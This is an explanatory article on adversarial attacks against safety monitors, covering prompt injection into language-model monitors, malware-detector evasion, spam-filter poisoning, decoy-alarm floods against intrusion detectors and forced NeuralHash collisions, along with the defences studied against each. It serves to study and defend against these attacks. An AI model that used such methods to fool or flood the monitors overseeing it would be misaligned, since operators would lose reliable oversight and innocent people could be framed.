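# Attacker control over AI safety monitors: missed detections, forced alarms and dictated reports

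## What a safety monitor reports, and three degrees of control over it

A safety monitor is a trained classifier or language model that reads content and reports whether it is dangerous. Spam filters and virus scanners are the oldest examples. Newer ones include guard models, which block requests to a chatbot or answers from it, and language models that read a whole file or transcript and write a paragraph about it. Organisations use monitors because their staff could not read everything, so the monitor's report often determines what happens to a message, a program or a user's account.

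Some people who supply the content a monitor checks want to influence its report. A spammer wants the filter to pass spam. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the hypothetical example of a merchant who wants an intrusion detector to mistake a competitor's customers for attackers and turn them away. Someone else might want a monitor to make a specific accusation against a particular file. These aims require different degrees of control, and a defence against one can leave the monitor vulnerable to another.

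### From content to consequence

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of attacks on machine learning, describes four steps in how a system handles data. The system collects an input, turns it into features that the model can use, computes an output, and passes that output to a person or another system that acts on it. In a network intrusion detector, the input is traffic, the features describe connections between machines, and the output is a label such as "attack". The action may be to filter all future traffic from the sending address, which can continue after the traffic that triggered it has stopped.

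In many monitors, the computing step has two parts. The model gives the content x a score s(x), say between 0 and 1, which is higher for more suspicious content. The operator picks a threshold t that turns the score into a verdict: unsafe if s(x) ≥ t, and safe otherwise. When the verdict is "unsafe", the system may block the content, let it through with a log entry, or pass the case to a human reviewer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that sends its uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to fool the detector, usually by simple means such as cropping or blurring an image. Operators can also punish the sender, and the NIST taxonomy lists banning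 users whose intentions appear malicious as one response to an attack.

Sometimes the monitor gives no usable verdict because it crashes, runs out of time or returns an empty answer. A system fails open if it then lets the content through, and fails closed if it holds the content back.

A monitor can be wrong in two ways. A miss, or false negative, is dangerous content that it reports as safe. A false alarm, or false positive, is harmless content that it reports as unsafe. Moving the threshold t reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a scanner reads 10,000 files a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. Its operators get about 100 false alarms a day and at most 10 true ones. If they raise t to reduce the false alarms, the scanner misses more of the dangerous files. The number of alarms that people have time to read therefore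 limits how sensitive the monitor can be, even when nobody is attacking it.

### What the attacker can touch and what the attacker knows

Most attacks alter the content the monitor reads and leave the monitor itself alone. Others, usually called poisoning, alter the training data so that the monitor learns the wrong lesson before anyone uses it. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a spammer who sends innocent messages that use the words of a planned advertisement in a different order. A filter that only counts words cannot tell the two apart, and if it trains on the innocent messages it may later let the advertisement in. As Barreno and colleagues recount, Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in 1993 that an attacker who controls a share ε/(1+ε) of the training examples can in general stop a learner from reaching an error rate of ε. For an error rate of 10%, that share is about 9%.

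Attackers also differ in what they know about the monitor. In a white-box attack, they have its internal parameters and can calculate which change to the content will move the score most. In a black-box attack, they can only submit content and see the result, which may be a score or only the verdict. Black-box attacks can still be effective. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. An attacker can also build a substitute model, develop the attack on it with full access, and then use that attack on the real target. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns* that black-box attackers always know something about their target. Anyone who attacks a malware detector, for example, knows that it is built to detect malware and has some idea of the kind of features it uses.

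In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) measured how much knowledge of a detector helps an attacker. They took Android malware that various detectors had caught and added up to 100 code fragments from harmless apps, one at a time, until the detector changed its verdict. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the monitor gives the output the attacker wanted, here "benign". Averaged over the detectors without the protection that the paper studies, an attacker who chose fragments blindly and saw only the verdict succeeded 62.3% of the time. An attacker who could see the score and kept only the fragments that lowered it succeeded 89.5% of the time. The white-box attacker reached 96.4%, so hiding a detector's parameters but not its score lowered the success rate by only about 7 percentage points. More knowledge did not always help, as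 one query-guided method reached 61.3%, slightly below blind choice.

A monitor built on a language model receives its instructions ("report whether this file is malicious") and the file itself as one stream of text, so text inside the file can act as a further instruction. This attack is called prompt injection. The NIST taxonomy compares it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases that exploits the same flaw. It distinguishes direct injection, by the person using the model, from indirect injection, by a third party who plants text in a document or web page that the model will later read. A monitor that scans other people's files is exposed to the indirect kind. Among the effects that researchers have shown on language models in general, Vassilev and colleagues list false summaries, answers whose content the attacker specified, and empty output. An attacker can write the wanted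 report in plain words and see whether the language model repeats it, whereas attacking an ordinary classifier requires searching for an input that happens to give the wanted label.

### The three degrees

Let f be the monitor, f(x) its output on content x, and Y the set of outputs it can give. Let A(x) be the set of versions of x that the attacker can produce, including x itself, since the attacker can always leave it unchanged. Each version must preserve what the content is. For example, a spammer gains nothing by deleting the advertisement to get a message past the filter.

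- **Miss:** for a dangerous x, there is some x′ in A(x) with f(x′) = safe.
- **Forced false alarm:** for a harmless x, there is some x′ in A(x) with f(x′) = unsafe.
- **Full control:** for every x and every output y in Y, there is some x′ in A(x) with f(x′) = y.

Much depends on A(x), and people who discuss attacks often leave it vague. Malware authors can rewrite their own program however they like as long as it still runs. Herzog and colleagues also require a realistic change to look plausible and survive the monitor's preprocessing. When an attacker wants to force a false alarm, the content often belongs to someone else, and the attacker may only be able to append a comment to a shared document or send the victim a picture. A(x) can therefore vary greatly from file to file, even for the same attacker.

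The first two definitions concern a single x, while full control covers every x. Real attacks fall in between, and an attack success rate measures how close they come to full control. If the monitor has only two labels, an attacker who can cause a miss for every dangerous x and a false alarm for every harmless one already has full control.

Suppose a monitor answers only "safe" or "unsafe" and, without interference, correctly judges two files, a piece of ransomware and a calculator program. Full control means being able to get either answer on either file. The attacker gets the correct answers by doing nothing. Getting the ransomware reported as safe takes a miss, and getting the calculator reported as unsafe takes a forced false alarm, so an attacker who can cause both has full control. This holds only if the monitor judges unaltered content correctly. If it already passes a dangerous file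 by mistake, the attacker doesn't need to cause a miss but may have no way to make the monitor flag that file, though few attackers would mind.

Suppose the monitor has four labels instead: safe, malware, fraud and weapons. Two files and four labels make eight cases, and the same two powers guarantee only four of them. The attacker can get the ransomware reported as malware or as safe, and the calculator reported as safe or as one of the three accusations, but can't choose which accusation. An attacker who wants the calculator's author accused of trafficking in weapons may get "malware" every time. Getting the monitor to make a chosen accusation against harmless content or its owner is called framing, and it takes more control than forcing a false alarm.

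The gap between forcing an alarm and dictating a report is wider when the monitor gives a numerical score. If a system holds content for review above 50 out of 100 and suspends the account above 90, an attacker who can push a harmless file's score above 50 can't necessarily get the account suspended. A monitor that writes text has a practically unlimited number of possible outputs. An attacker dictates a report by making the monitor produce a chosen label, score or paragraph for one piece of content. Full control is the ability to do this at will.

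Forcing a particular output is harder than causing any error, though research on other classifiers suggests that it can be only modestly harder. Papernot and colleagues report an attack on a classifier of handwritten digits that produced a chosen wrong digit 97% of the time while altering about 4% of the features on average. Speech recognition is a closer parallel to a monitor that writes reports, because its output is free text. According to the NIST taxonomy, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner could make a nearly identical copy of a recording that the system transcribed as any text they chose.

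What an attacker gains from control also depends on the monitor's range of outputs. An attacker who can both cause missed detections and force alarms has full control of a two-label monitor, but can only choose between a yes and a no. A monitor that names a crime, a culprit and a degree of confidence is more useful to its operator, but also gives an attacker more to dictate.

### A score that can only rise

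An attacker does not always gain the ability to cause misses before the ability to force false alarms, as one well-studied family of malware detectors shows.

Many detectors treat an app as a set of features, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. The simplest ones add up a weight for each feature. Suppose sending text messages counts +3, hiding the app's icon counts +2, and the threshold is 4. An app that does both scores 5, and the detector flags it. If a weather display and a calendar each count −1 because they are common in harmless apps, adding both lowers the score to 3, and the malware passes even though it still sends text messages and hides its icon.

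Forbidding negative weights prevents this. Harmless features then have no effect on the score, so the malware stays at 5 however many its author adds. The score is monotone, meaning that added features can raise it but never lower it. Herzog and colleagues build a more elaborate version, MalSets, which turns each feature into a list of numbers, keeps the highest value at each position across all the features, and takes a weighted sum of those values, with no negative weights. A new feature can raise the highest value at a position or leave it unchanged, so for an app with features S and any added features o, s(S ∪ o) ≥ s(S). None of their five attacks, including the white-box one, caused a miss by adding features.

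This protection lowers accuracy, since the detector has to ignore real evidence that a program is harmless. MalSets reached an F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, of 38.4 out of 100, against 48.1 for the same design without the restriction. Monotone versions of three older detectors lost between 23% and 65% of the originals' F1 scores. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, cite a 13% drop in detection rate for an earlier monotone classifier and attribute it to the strength of the property, which means that inserting features into *any* program makes it look more malicious.

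"Any program" includes harmless ones. Let M be the features of some malware that the detector flags, and C those of the calculator. Adding all of M to C gives a set that contains M, so s(C ∪ M) ≥ s(M) ≥ t, and the detector must flag the calculator. The detector reads the app's code without running it, so the added code can go unused and the calculator will still work. The same inequality that rules out the miss therefore makes the forced false alarm possible. Herzog and colleagues note that a harmless app given all the features of a piece of malware would score at least as high as the malware. Their attack experiments test only for misses, but they also warn that harmless apps altered in this way could help someone poison the detector.

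Later additions also cannot reverse a malicious verdict. Kaspersky Lab's *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies the idea to logs of a running program's actions. Each new line can only increase the probability of a malicious verdict, and once the model classifies the program as malware, that verdict stands until the end of the log. This works well for catching a program that delays its malicious behavior, but a harmless program that has triggered the alarm cannot clear itself by behaving well afterwards.

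*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) justifies this lopsided design on the grounds that a malware author needs to get a working malicious file through, and treats that as the only attack worth worrying about in malware detection. The assumption is reasonable where an alarm takes only a moment's attention and nobody but the author can touch the file. It looks much weaker where an alarm deletes files or bans accounts. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes harmless software deliberately altered so that a scanner classes it as malware. It lists loss of user trust in the antivirus product and costly blocks on legitimate vendors as likely damage. The paper produces these files with existing tools for disguising malware, reversing the condition under which the tools stop.

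A detector can sometimes resist misses without becoming vulnerable to forced false alarms. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) identifies two ways to build a robust detector. The first is monotone and uses features that an attacker can only increase. The second uses only features that an attacker can hardly change, and it works with any classifier. If attackers can't change the features, they can neither cause a miss nor force a false alarm, so the detector has two-sided robustness. Such features are scarce, and even the monotone guarantee covers only additions. Herzog and colleagues leave open what happens when malware authors remove incriminating features without breaking the program.

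### Older names for the same attacks

Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks along three axes in 2010, and much of the field still speaks their language. An attack is causative if it tampers with the training data and exploratory if it only exploits the finished classifier. It is an integrity attack if it works through misses, because hostile material gets in, and an availability attack if it works through false alarms, because legitimate material cannot. It is targeted if the attacker cares about one particular input and indiscriminate if a broad class of inputs will do. Their own examples come from spam filtering:

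| | Integrity (misses) | Availability (usually false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | Mis-train the filter so that planned spam gets through | Mis-train the filter so that it blocks normal mail |
| **Exploratory** | Reword or obfuscate spam | Send spam in the victim's name, so that bounces and angry replies bury the inbox |

The example in the last cell involves no false alarm. The filter classifies those replies correctly, but there are too many of them. Barreno and colleagues acknowledged that exploratory availability attacks on the learning part of a system were "not common", and guessed that anyone who wanted to disrupt a service without touching the training data had easier ways to do it. Their closest example of a false alarm forced by input alone was a hypothetical in which an attacker sends intrusions that seem to come from an innocent machine, and the defence blocks that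 machine.

Barreno and colleagues also considered only classifiers with two labels and left other outputs to future work. With two labels, integrity and availability cover every possible error, so their scheme needed no term for a dictated report. Biggio and Roli supplied one by adding another axis, error specificity. An error is generic if any wrong class will satisfy the attacker and specific if only one will. They also warn that "targeted" has two meanings. Some authors, including Barreno and colleagues, use it for attacks aimed at a chosen input, and others use it for attacks aimed at a chosen output. The NIST taxonomy uses the word in the output sense for attacks on inputs and in the input sense for poisoning.

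The NIST taxonomy keeps the older division by stage, now as training-time and deployment-time attacks, and keeps integrity and availability as names for the attacker's goals. It adds privacy, the theft of information about the model or its data, and for generative AI a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the restrictions an owner has placed on a system. But it defines the two older goals differently. An integrity violation is now any interference that makes a system produce outputs in line with the attacker's objective, whatever the direction of the error. An availability breakdown is a disruption of other people's timely and reliable access to the service. The deployment-time availability attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe for classifiers increases the model's computing time and energy use.

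The taxonomy defines evasion as altering an input to change the model's prediction. A virus disguised to avoid detection and a calculator altered to raise a false alarm therefore both count as evasion, and both violate integrity. The false alarm becomes an availability violation only when it keeps people from using the service. Much of the malware literature still uses "evasion" only for missed detections, and the 0% that Herzog and colleagues report for MalSets uses the term in this narrower sense.

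## Decoy alarms against intrusion detectors and a spam filter, 2001 to 2008

By 2001, attackers could force false alarms from network intrusion detectors. Many of these detectors, including the free program Snort, compare network traffic with signatures, which are handwritten rules that describe known attacks. Signature detectors are simpler than trained monitors because they don't learn from data, but staff must divide their attention among the alerts from either kind.

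### Alarms from published rules

A Snort rule lists conditions that a packet, a small unit of network traffic, must meet to set off an alert. They may cover the packet's protocol, its source and destination, and a string of bytes in its contents. In early 2001 Snort checked packets one at a time, so even a harmless packet set off the alert if it met the rule's conditions. Anyone could download the rules and work out what would trigger each alert.

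Coretez Giovanni automated this work in a program called Stick. *Fun with Packets* describes how Giovanni treated the rule format as a programming language and wrote a compiler that turned a file of rules into a packet generator. The packets were hard to filter out because they carried random source addresses. Giovanni's stated target was the staff. Organisations hire just enough people to handle the normal number of alarms, so a large number of false alarms leaves nobody free to find the real attack.

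In a message that Klemencic forwarded in *Re: Statefull inspection on IDS - Stick* (2001), Giovanni reported that Stick produced about 250 alarms a second. Snort used all of its computer's processing power and began dropping packets, and a commercial detector, ISS RealSecure, failed two seconds into the attack in repeated tests. Habu (2001), in *Is Stick not dangerous?*, reported that Snort crashed after about 20 seconds. These detectors listened to traffic but did not relay it, so the network kept running when they crashed. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, had already described this weakness, known as failing open. An attacker could therefore crash a detector with false alarms and then carry out a real intrusion unobserved.

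Krebs (2001), in *Intrusion Detection Systems*, reported that the FBI's infrastructure protection centre issued a public warning about a tool of this kind on 15 March 2001. LinuxSecurity's *Stick causes an anti hacking panic* relayed the view that the warning was bureaucratic panic, since Giovanni was already helping security companies to prepare. Brumley (2001), in *Re: Stick DOS*, compared the attack to ringing a neighbour's doorbell and running away. However, an attacker could also use the false alarms to distract defenders from a real intrusion.

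The tool Snot also translated Snort's rules directly into packets. In *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator for the Black-Box Testing*, Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003) gave it the rules for Snort 1.8.6, and it triggered the correct alert for 528 of 1,212 rules (43.6%). Snot's author had written it for the older 1.8.3 rule format, so the result reflects outdated code as well as the method.

In *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS* (2001), Patton, Yurcik and Doss called the decoy-alarm attack "squealing", after the pig in Snort's logo. They built a packet-writing tool, which they did not release, and tested it on Snort 1.6.3. The tool reproduced almost all of Snort's signatures, so it could set off several hundred different alarms, one after another or all at once. They thought other detectors were probably vulnerable too, but they tested only Snort and did not measure how security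 staff would respond.

They did describe what an attacker might do with the alarms. The simplest use is to hide a real attack among false ones. An attacker can also forge the source address so that an innocent organisation appears to be the attacker, or plant enough false alarms to discredit the detector's records as evidence. In what they call target conditioning, the attacker repeats some activity until the staff investigate it, decide it is harmless and start to ignore the alert. The attacker then uses the same activity to break in, so the forced false alarms lead the staff to miss a real attack.

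These attacks let an attacker do more than cause a false alarm. The attacker could choose the accusation by choosing which rule to match, and choose who was blamed by forging the address. Framing someone this way was easy because the rules specified exactly what would trigger each accusation. Mutz and colleagues also found a way to make Snort report a serious attack as a minor one, because Snort 1.8.6 stopped checking a packet after raising an alert for one matching rule. Attackers still did not have full control over Snort, since decoys could make a real attack's alert harder to find but could not withdraw it.

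### The alarm budget

Tedesco and Aickelin (2008), in *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation*, list three possible effects of alarm flooding, which means raising so many false alarms that real ones go unread or the monitor is switched off:

- The detector's storage fills up, and it can log nothing further.
- Alerts arrive faster than the detector can send them on, so it loses some or stops working.
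- False information overwhelms the analysts, who can no longer pick out the real attacks.

More storage and faster software help with the first two. The third depends on how much people can read, and simple arithmetic shows that an attacker needs to do little.

Suppose the staff can read B = 200 alerts a day. On an ordinary day 10 real alerts and 190 accidental false ones arrive, and the staff read them all. An attacker then adds D = 9,800 decoys that look like the rest. If the staff choose alerts at random, the probability that they read any particular real one is

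B / (10 + 190 + D) = 200 / 10,000 = 2%.

On average they read 0.2 real alerts a day instead of 10. The probability that they read none of the ten is about 82%. At the speed Giovanni reported for Stick, sending 9,800 decoys takes about 39 seconds.

Doubling the staff would raise the probability only to 4%, and reading everything would take fifty times the staff. The attacker could cancel the gain from doubling the staff by sending decoys for another 40 seconds. Tedesco and Aickelin add in *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* that operators' capacity grows at best in proportion to their number, because people working together on a complex analysis also have to coordinate.

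Real analysts do not choose alerts at random. If a simple check removes 90% of the decoys, 1,180 alerts remain and the probability rises to 17%. But if analysts read the most severe alerts first, an attacker who can choose the accusation will make every decoy severe, and a real alert with a lower rating may never be read.

The people who review alarms often have little time to spare even before an attacker adds decoys. The magazine ;login: reported in 2001 that Jon Lasser saw tens of thousands of Snort alerts a day at one site, despite carefully trimmed rules. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* had explained in 2000 that a detector that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless activity produces more alarms than the attacks do.

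Axelsson imagines a site with a few tens of workstations that logs 1,000,000 records a day. Ten records make up an event, so there are 100,000 events, of which two are intrusions. Let I stand for an intrusion and A for an alarm. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is real is

P(I|A) = P(I)·P(A|I) / [P(I)·P(A|I) + P(¬I)·P(A|¬I)].

Here P(I) is 2 in 100,000, P(A|I) is the detection rate, and P(A|¬I) is the false alarm rate, the share of harmless events that set off an alarm. If the detector catches both intrusions and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, it raises about one false alarm a day, and two alarms in three are real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, which still sounds low, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2 alarms in 102 are real. Improving the detection rate makes little difference. At the lower false alarm rate, 58% of alarms are real even if the detector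 catches only 70% of intrusions.

Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. In the published tests Axelsson reviewed, several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than the target of 1 in 100,000. Studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time, but Axelsson knew of no such experiments in computer security.

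This calculation treats the false alarm rate as a property of the detector on ordinary traffic, but decoys let an attacker control that rate. Stick could produce Axelsson's 100 false alarms in under half a second, and that many would make 98% of a day's alarms false.

### Checking the connection and thinning the flood

The first defence was to make each decoy harder to send. Much internet traffic uses TCP, a protocol in which two computers exchange three opening messages before they send any data. Tedesco and Aickelin compare this to a telephone call, where the caller must dial and wait for an answer before talking. Stick had sent data without opening a connection, and Snort had raised the alarm anyway.

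In June 2001, Martin Roesch, who wrote Snort, announced a fix, a new module that tracked open connections (quoted in Nilsen, *RE: Stream4 and other stuff*, 2001). With one option switched on, Snort raised alerts about TCP traffic only if the connection had been properly opened or traffic had flowed both ways. Roesch wrote that Snort then completely ignored the TCP decoys from Stick and Snot. He announced the finished version in *Snort 1.8 released* (2001) on 9 July, about four months after the FBI warning.

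When a detector checked for a connection before raising an alarm, an outside attacker had to send at least three messages for each alarm and find a computer on the monitored network that would answer. The check did not help with protocols that have no opening exchange, such as UDP and ICMP, which accounted for 264 (22%) of the 1,212 rules that Mutz and colleagues tried. A detector that waits for a connection will also miss real attacks that consist of a single packet. Giovanni had found two detectors that checked connections first, but they failed to detect many other attacks.

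The check is also weaker against someone who can imitate both ends of a conversation. In *Deceptive Self-Attack for Cyber-Defense*, Chandler and Wick built a tool in 2023 that generates traffic to match the public rules of Suricata, another detector, including a simulated opening exchange when a rule requires one. They wanted to help defenders by making intruders believe that a rival was attacking the same network. Patton and colleagues had proposed a stricter check that placed sensors on both sides of the firewall, so that a detector could identify conversations in which both halves came from outside.

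Another defense against floods of decoy alarms is to limit the rate of alerts. Tedesco and Aickelin used a token bucket, which allows short bursts but caps the long-run rate. Tokens arrive at a fixed rate of r per second and collect in a bucket that holds at most b, and each alert uses one token. At most b + rT alerts can pass in T seconds, however many the attacker triggers. When they replayed a recorded flood of 587,482 packets with r = 1 and b = 10, the number of alerts fell from 300,299 to 109.

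Reducing the number of alerts helps only if the real ones are kept. A filter that cut the 10,000 alerts in the earlier example to 200 at random would keep each real one with a probability of 2%, the same chance it had with the human readers. Tedesco and Aickelin recognised that throttling could help an attacker hide. As one remedy, they suggest keeping a single copy of a repeated alert with a count of the repetitions. This loses little if the alerts are identical, but Stick varied the addresses, so its alerts were not identical.

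Their other remedy is to correlate alerts before dropping any. The detector uses a map of the steps an intruder could take through the network, given each machine's known weaknesses. Each step has its own token bucket, so a flood that imitates one step does not use up the tokens for another. In their test, this design reduced 300,741 alerts to 696. However, the recording contained a simple flood and no real multi-step attack, so the test could not show whether the filter would have kept the alerts that mattered. The map also has to be complete, because an alert about an unlisted weakness does not fit any step.

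### Teaching a spam filter to reject ordinary mail

Some detectors generate their own rules from the traffic they monitor, and an attacker can exploit that too. Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok attacked one such detector, Autograph, in 2006, as Nelson, Barreno and colleagues recount in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. Their machine first behaved badly enough for Autograph to mark it as suspicious, then sent traffic that resembled legitimate traffic. From that traffic, Autograph derived rules that blocked legitimate users.

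Nelson and colleagues tried the same idea in 2008 on SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Their attacker wants the filter to reject other people's legitimate mail but cannot alter that mail, so the attacker must force false alarms by changing the filter through its training data. In the older vocabulary, this is a causative availability attack. Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on the mail it receives. The attacker sends messages that the organisation correctly labels as spam, but fills them with words that appear in ordinary mail.

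SpamBayes gives each word a raw score of p / (p + q), where p is the share of spam containing the word and q is the share of legitimate mail containing it. In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a supplier's name that appears in 20 legitimate messages and no spam has a score of 0. After 101 attack messages containing the name are added as spam, p is 101/5,101, or about 2%, while q is still 0.4%, and the score rises to 83%. The same attack raises the score of a more common word, one that appears in 500 legitimate messages and 10 spam messages, only from 2% to 18%.

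The filter adjusts these scores for words it has rarely seen, then combines up to 150 of the most informative scores into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, it labels messages scoring up to 0.15 as legitimate, those above 0.9 as spam, and those in between as "unsure". Raising a word's score never lowers the message's score, and adding a word to an attack message does not change the other words' scores, so the attacker does best by including as many words as possible.

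Nelson and colleagues called this the dictionary attack. They tested it with 10,000 training messages of real mail, much of it from the energy company Enron. After they added 101 attack messages, 1% of the total, each containing 90,000 common words from the Usenet discussion forums, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. An English dictionary did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings. The attack hardly changed how the filter treated spam. The attacker hopes that users who keep losing real mail will turn the filter off and then see the spam as well. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because each message is so long. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together.

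A second attack, the focused attack, blocks only one chosen message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants a customer never to see a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words that the bid is likely to use, such as the competitor's name and products. Each attack message can be short, but the attacker has to guess the target's words. In tests on 20 randomly chosen messages and an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who sent 300 messages and guessed 30% of the target's words changed how the filter classified the target 60% of the time. (The paper gives the 300 messages as 16% of the training mail, but they are 6% of 5,000.) When the attacker sent 100 messages and guessed half the words, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

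The focused attack is harder to notice because a user who loses a single bid may never know it was sent, whereas losing a third of all mail will soon make them suspect the filter.

### Testing each message before training on it

Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. The first adjusts the filter's thresholds to its training data. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so a higher threshold may still separate them. In their experiment, the adjusted filter never classified legitimate mail as spam and marked only a moderate amount of it as unsure. But it also marked almost all the spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training mail. Users would have had to sort through that spam themselves, which is much of what the attacker wanted.

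The other defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests how each new message would affect the filter. It trains a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the new one, and compares the two versions' mistakes on 50 other messages. It repeats this five times with different samples and rejects the new message if it does too much harm on average. Each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognised by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cutoff between those values caught every dictionary message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test.

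RONI failed against the focused attack because it can only measure harm to mail the defender already has, and a focused attack targets a message that has not arrived yet. The contractor's spam may leave all 50 test messages unaffected and still cause the filter to block the bid.

By 2010 the same researchers had tested RONI on a larger scale. Their unoptimised version made training about a hundred times slower. It also rejected about 3% of harmless training messages, and the share of legitimate mail that the filter delivered correctly fell from 97% to 95%, but it still stopped every dictionary message. When the attacker knew every word of the target message, however, RONI removed only a quarter of the focused attack messages, and about four in five targets still failed to reach the inbox as legitimate mail.

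## Innocent pictures that match a forbidden one: Apple's NeuralHash, 2021

In August 2021 Apple announced a monitor whose false alarms could do much more harm to a single person than the decoy alarms of 2001, which wasted analysts' time, or the poisoned spam filter of 2008, which lost people's mail. It would check the photos that iPhone owners upload to iCloud, Apple's online storage, for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is a crime to possess in most countries. If Apple's staff confirmed an alarm, they would disable the owner's account and file a report that could reach the police.

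### A short code for each picture

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one pixel of a picture completely changes its cryptographic hash, but a perceptual hash should stay the same when the picture changes only slightly. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) shows a colour photo and its black-and-white version with the same perceptual hash.

Perceptual hashes let a company recognise copies of a known picture without keeping the picture. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) explains that companies in many countries must report and destroy any CSAM they come across, while a few organisations are legally allowed to keep it. These organisations give companies a list of hashes to compare with those of their users' pictures. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) does this.

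Apple's perceptual hash is called NeuralHash. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe how it works:

1. A neural network with 1.8 million parameters turns a picture of 360 by 360 pixels into 128 numbers that describe its visual features.
2. A fixed table of weights turns those 128 numbers into 96 others.
3. Each of the 96 numbers becomes one bit of the code, 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is not.

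Apple trained the network on pairs of pictures to give similar numbers to two versions of the same picture and dissimilar numbers to two different pictures. Apple stressed that NeuralHash was not a classifier and had never been trained on CSAM. Only the list contains information about what is forbidden. Together, the hash and the list form a safety monitor with two outputs, "match" and "no match".

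Two pictures with the same code form a collision. NeuralHash should produce collisions between copies of the same picture but not between unrelated pictures. A 96-bit code has about 8 × 10²⁸ possible values. If NeuralHash assigned these at random to a billion unrelated pictures, the chance that any two would share a code would be about 1 in 160 billion.

### From announcement to withdrawal

Under Apple's plan, the phone would compare each photo's code with an encrypted copy of the list before uploading the photo. It would then attach a "safety voucher" containing an encrypted record of the result and a small copy of the photo. The encryption would hide the result from both the phone and its owner. Apple's servers could open the vouchers of matching photos only after an account had collected a set number of matches. Staff would then look at the small copies and, if they saw CSAM, disable the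 account and report its owner to NCMEC, which works with law enforcement. The owner could appeal.

Security researchers and civil liberties groups immediately criticized the plan. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported on 13 August, a week after the announcement, that Apple had published a longer account of its safeguards. In that document, a security review of the new features, Apple (2021) acknowledged that someone might alter harmless pictures to match the list.

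Anyone with a recent Apple computer could already study the hash, because the software was on the machine. According to Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, a developer named Ygvar extracted the network's parameters and published them, and others searched public image collections and found unrelated pictures that had the same hash without any tampering. Such collisions would practically never happen if the hashes were random. Programs that created collisions on purpose soon appeared too.

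Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. The scanner never ran on customers' photos, so the experiments tested only the hash and not the other safeguards, which Apple described but never deployed.

### Forcing a collision

Avoiding a match is much easier than causing one. A picture avoids a match if its code differs from every listed code by at least one bit, as nearly all of the 8 × 10²⁸ possible codes do. To match a chosen code, an attacker has to get all 96 bits right. If each bit were a coin flip, an unrelated picture would have about 48 of them wrong.

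Struppek and colleagues measured how often an attacker could make an innocent picture match a forbidden one. They couldn't use the real list of codes, so they made a stand-in from the codes of 20,580 photos of dogs. They then tried to give each of 10,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard research collection, a code from the dog list. In this white-box attack, they used the extracted network to calculate which small changes to a picture would push its wrong bits towards the right values, and they penalised changes that made the picture look different. They allowed up to 10,000 rounds of adjustment per picture.

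The attack succeeded on 90.81% of the pictures, after about 1,190 rounds on average. The altered pictures had an average visual similarity of 0.96 to their originals, where 1 means identical. Most had some patches of odd colour, sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice. One photo of a protest march received the code of a completely different picture.

The attackers made their task easier by altering each picture to match the code on the list that was already closest to its own. If the codes were random, the closest of the 20,580 would differ from the picture's code in about 29 bits, compared with an average of 48 for a single code. The 90.81% is therefore the success rate for matching some code on the list, and a code fixed in advance would probably be harder to match.

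Bhatia and Meng chose their target codes in advance and worked without the network's parameters. They had found that NeuralHash is approximately linear. As one picture gradually turns into another, its code also moves gradually from the first picture's code to the second's, when it should jump at random. An attacker who can only submit pictures and read their codes can therefore tell when a change brings the code nearer to the target. Bhatia and Meng searched through mixtures of 250 ordinary photos for pictures whose codes came close to 150 target codes.

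On average, the results were about six standard deviations closer to the target than chance, equivalent to guessing about 77 of 96 coin flips correctly. No result matched all 96 bits, as Apple's system required. These attackers had less access and less choice of target than those of Struppek and colleagues, so we can't tell from the two studies which limitation mattered more. The studies do show that hiding the network's parameters would not have made the codes unpredictable.

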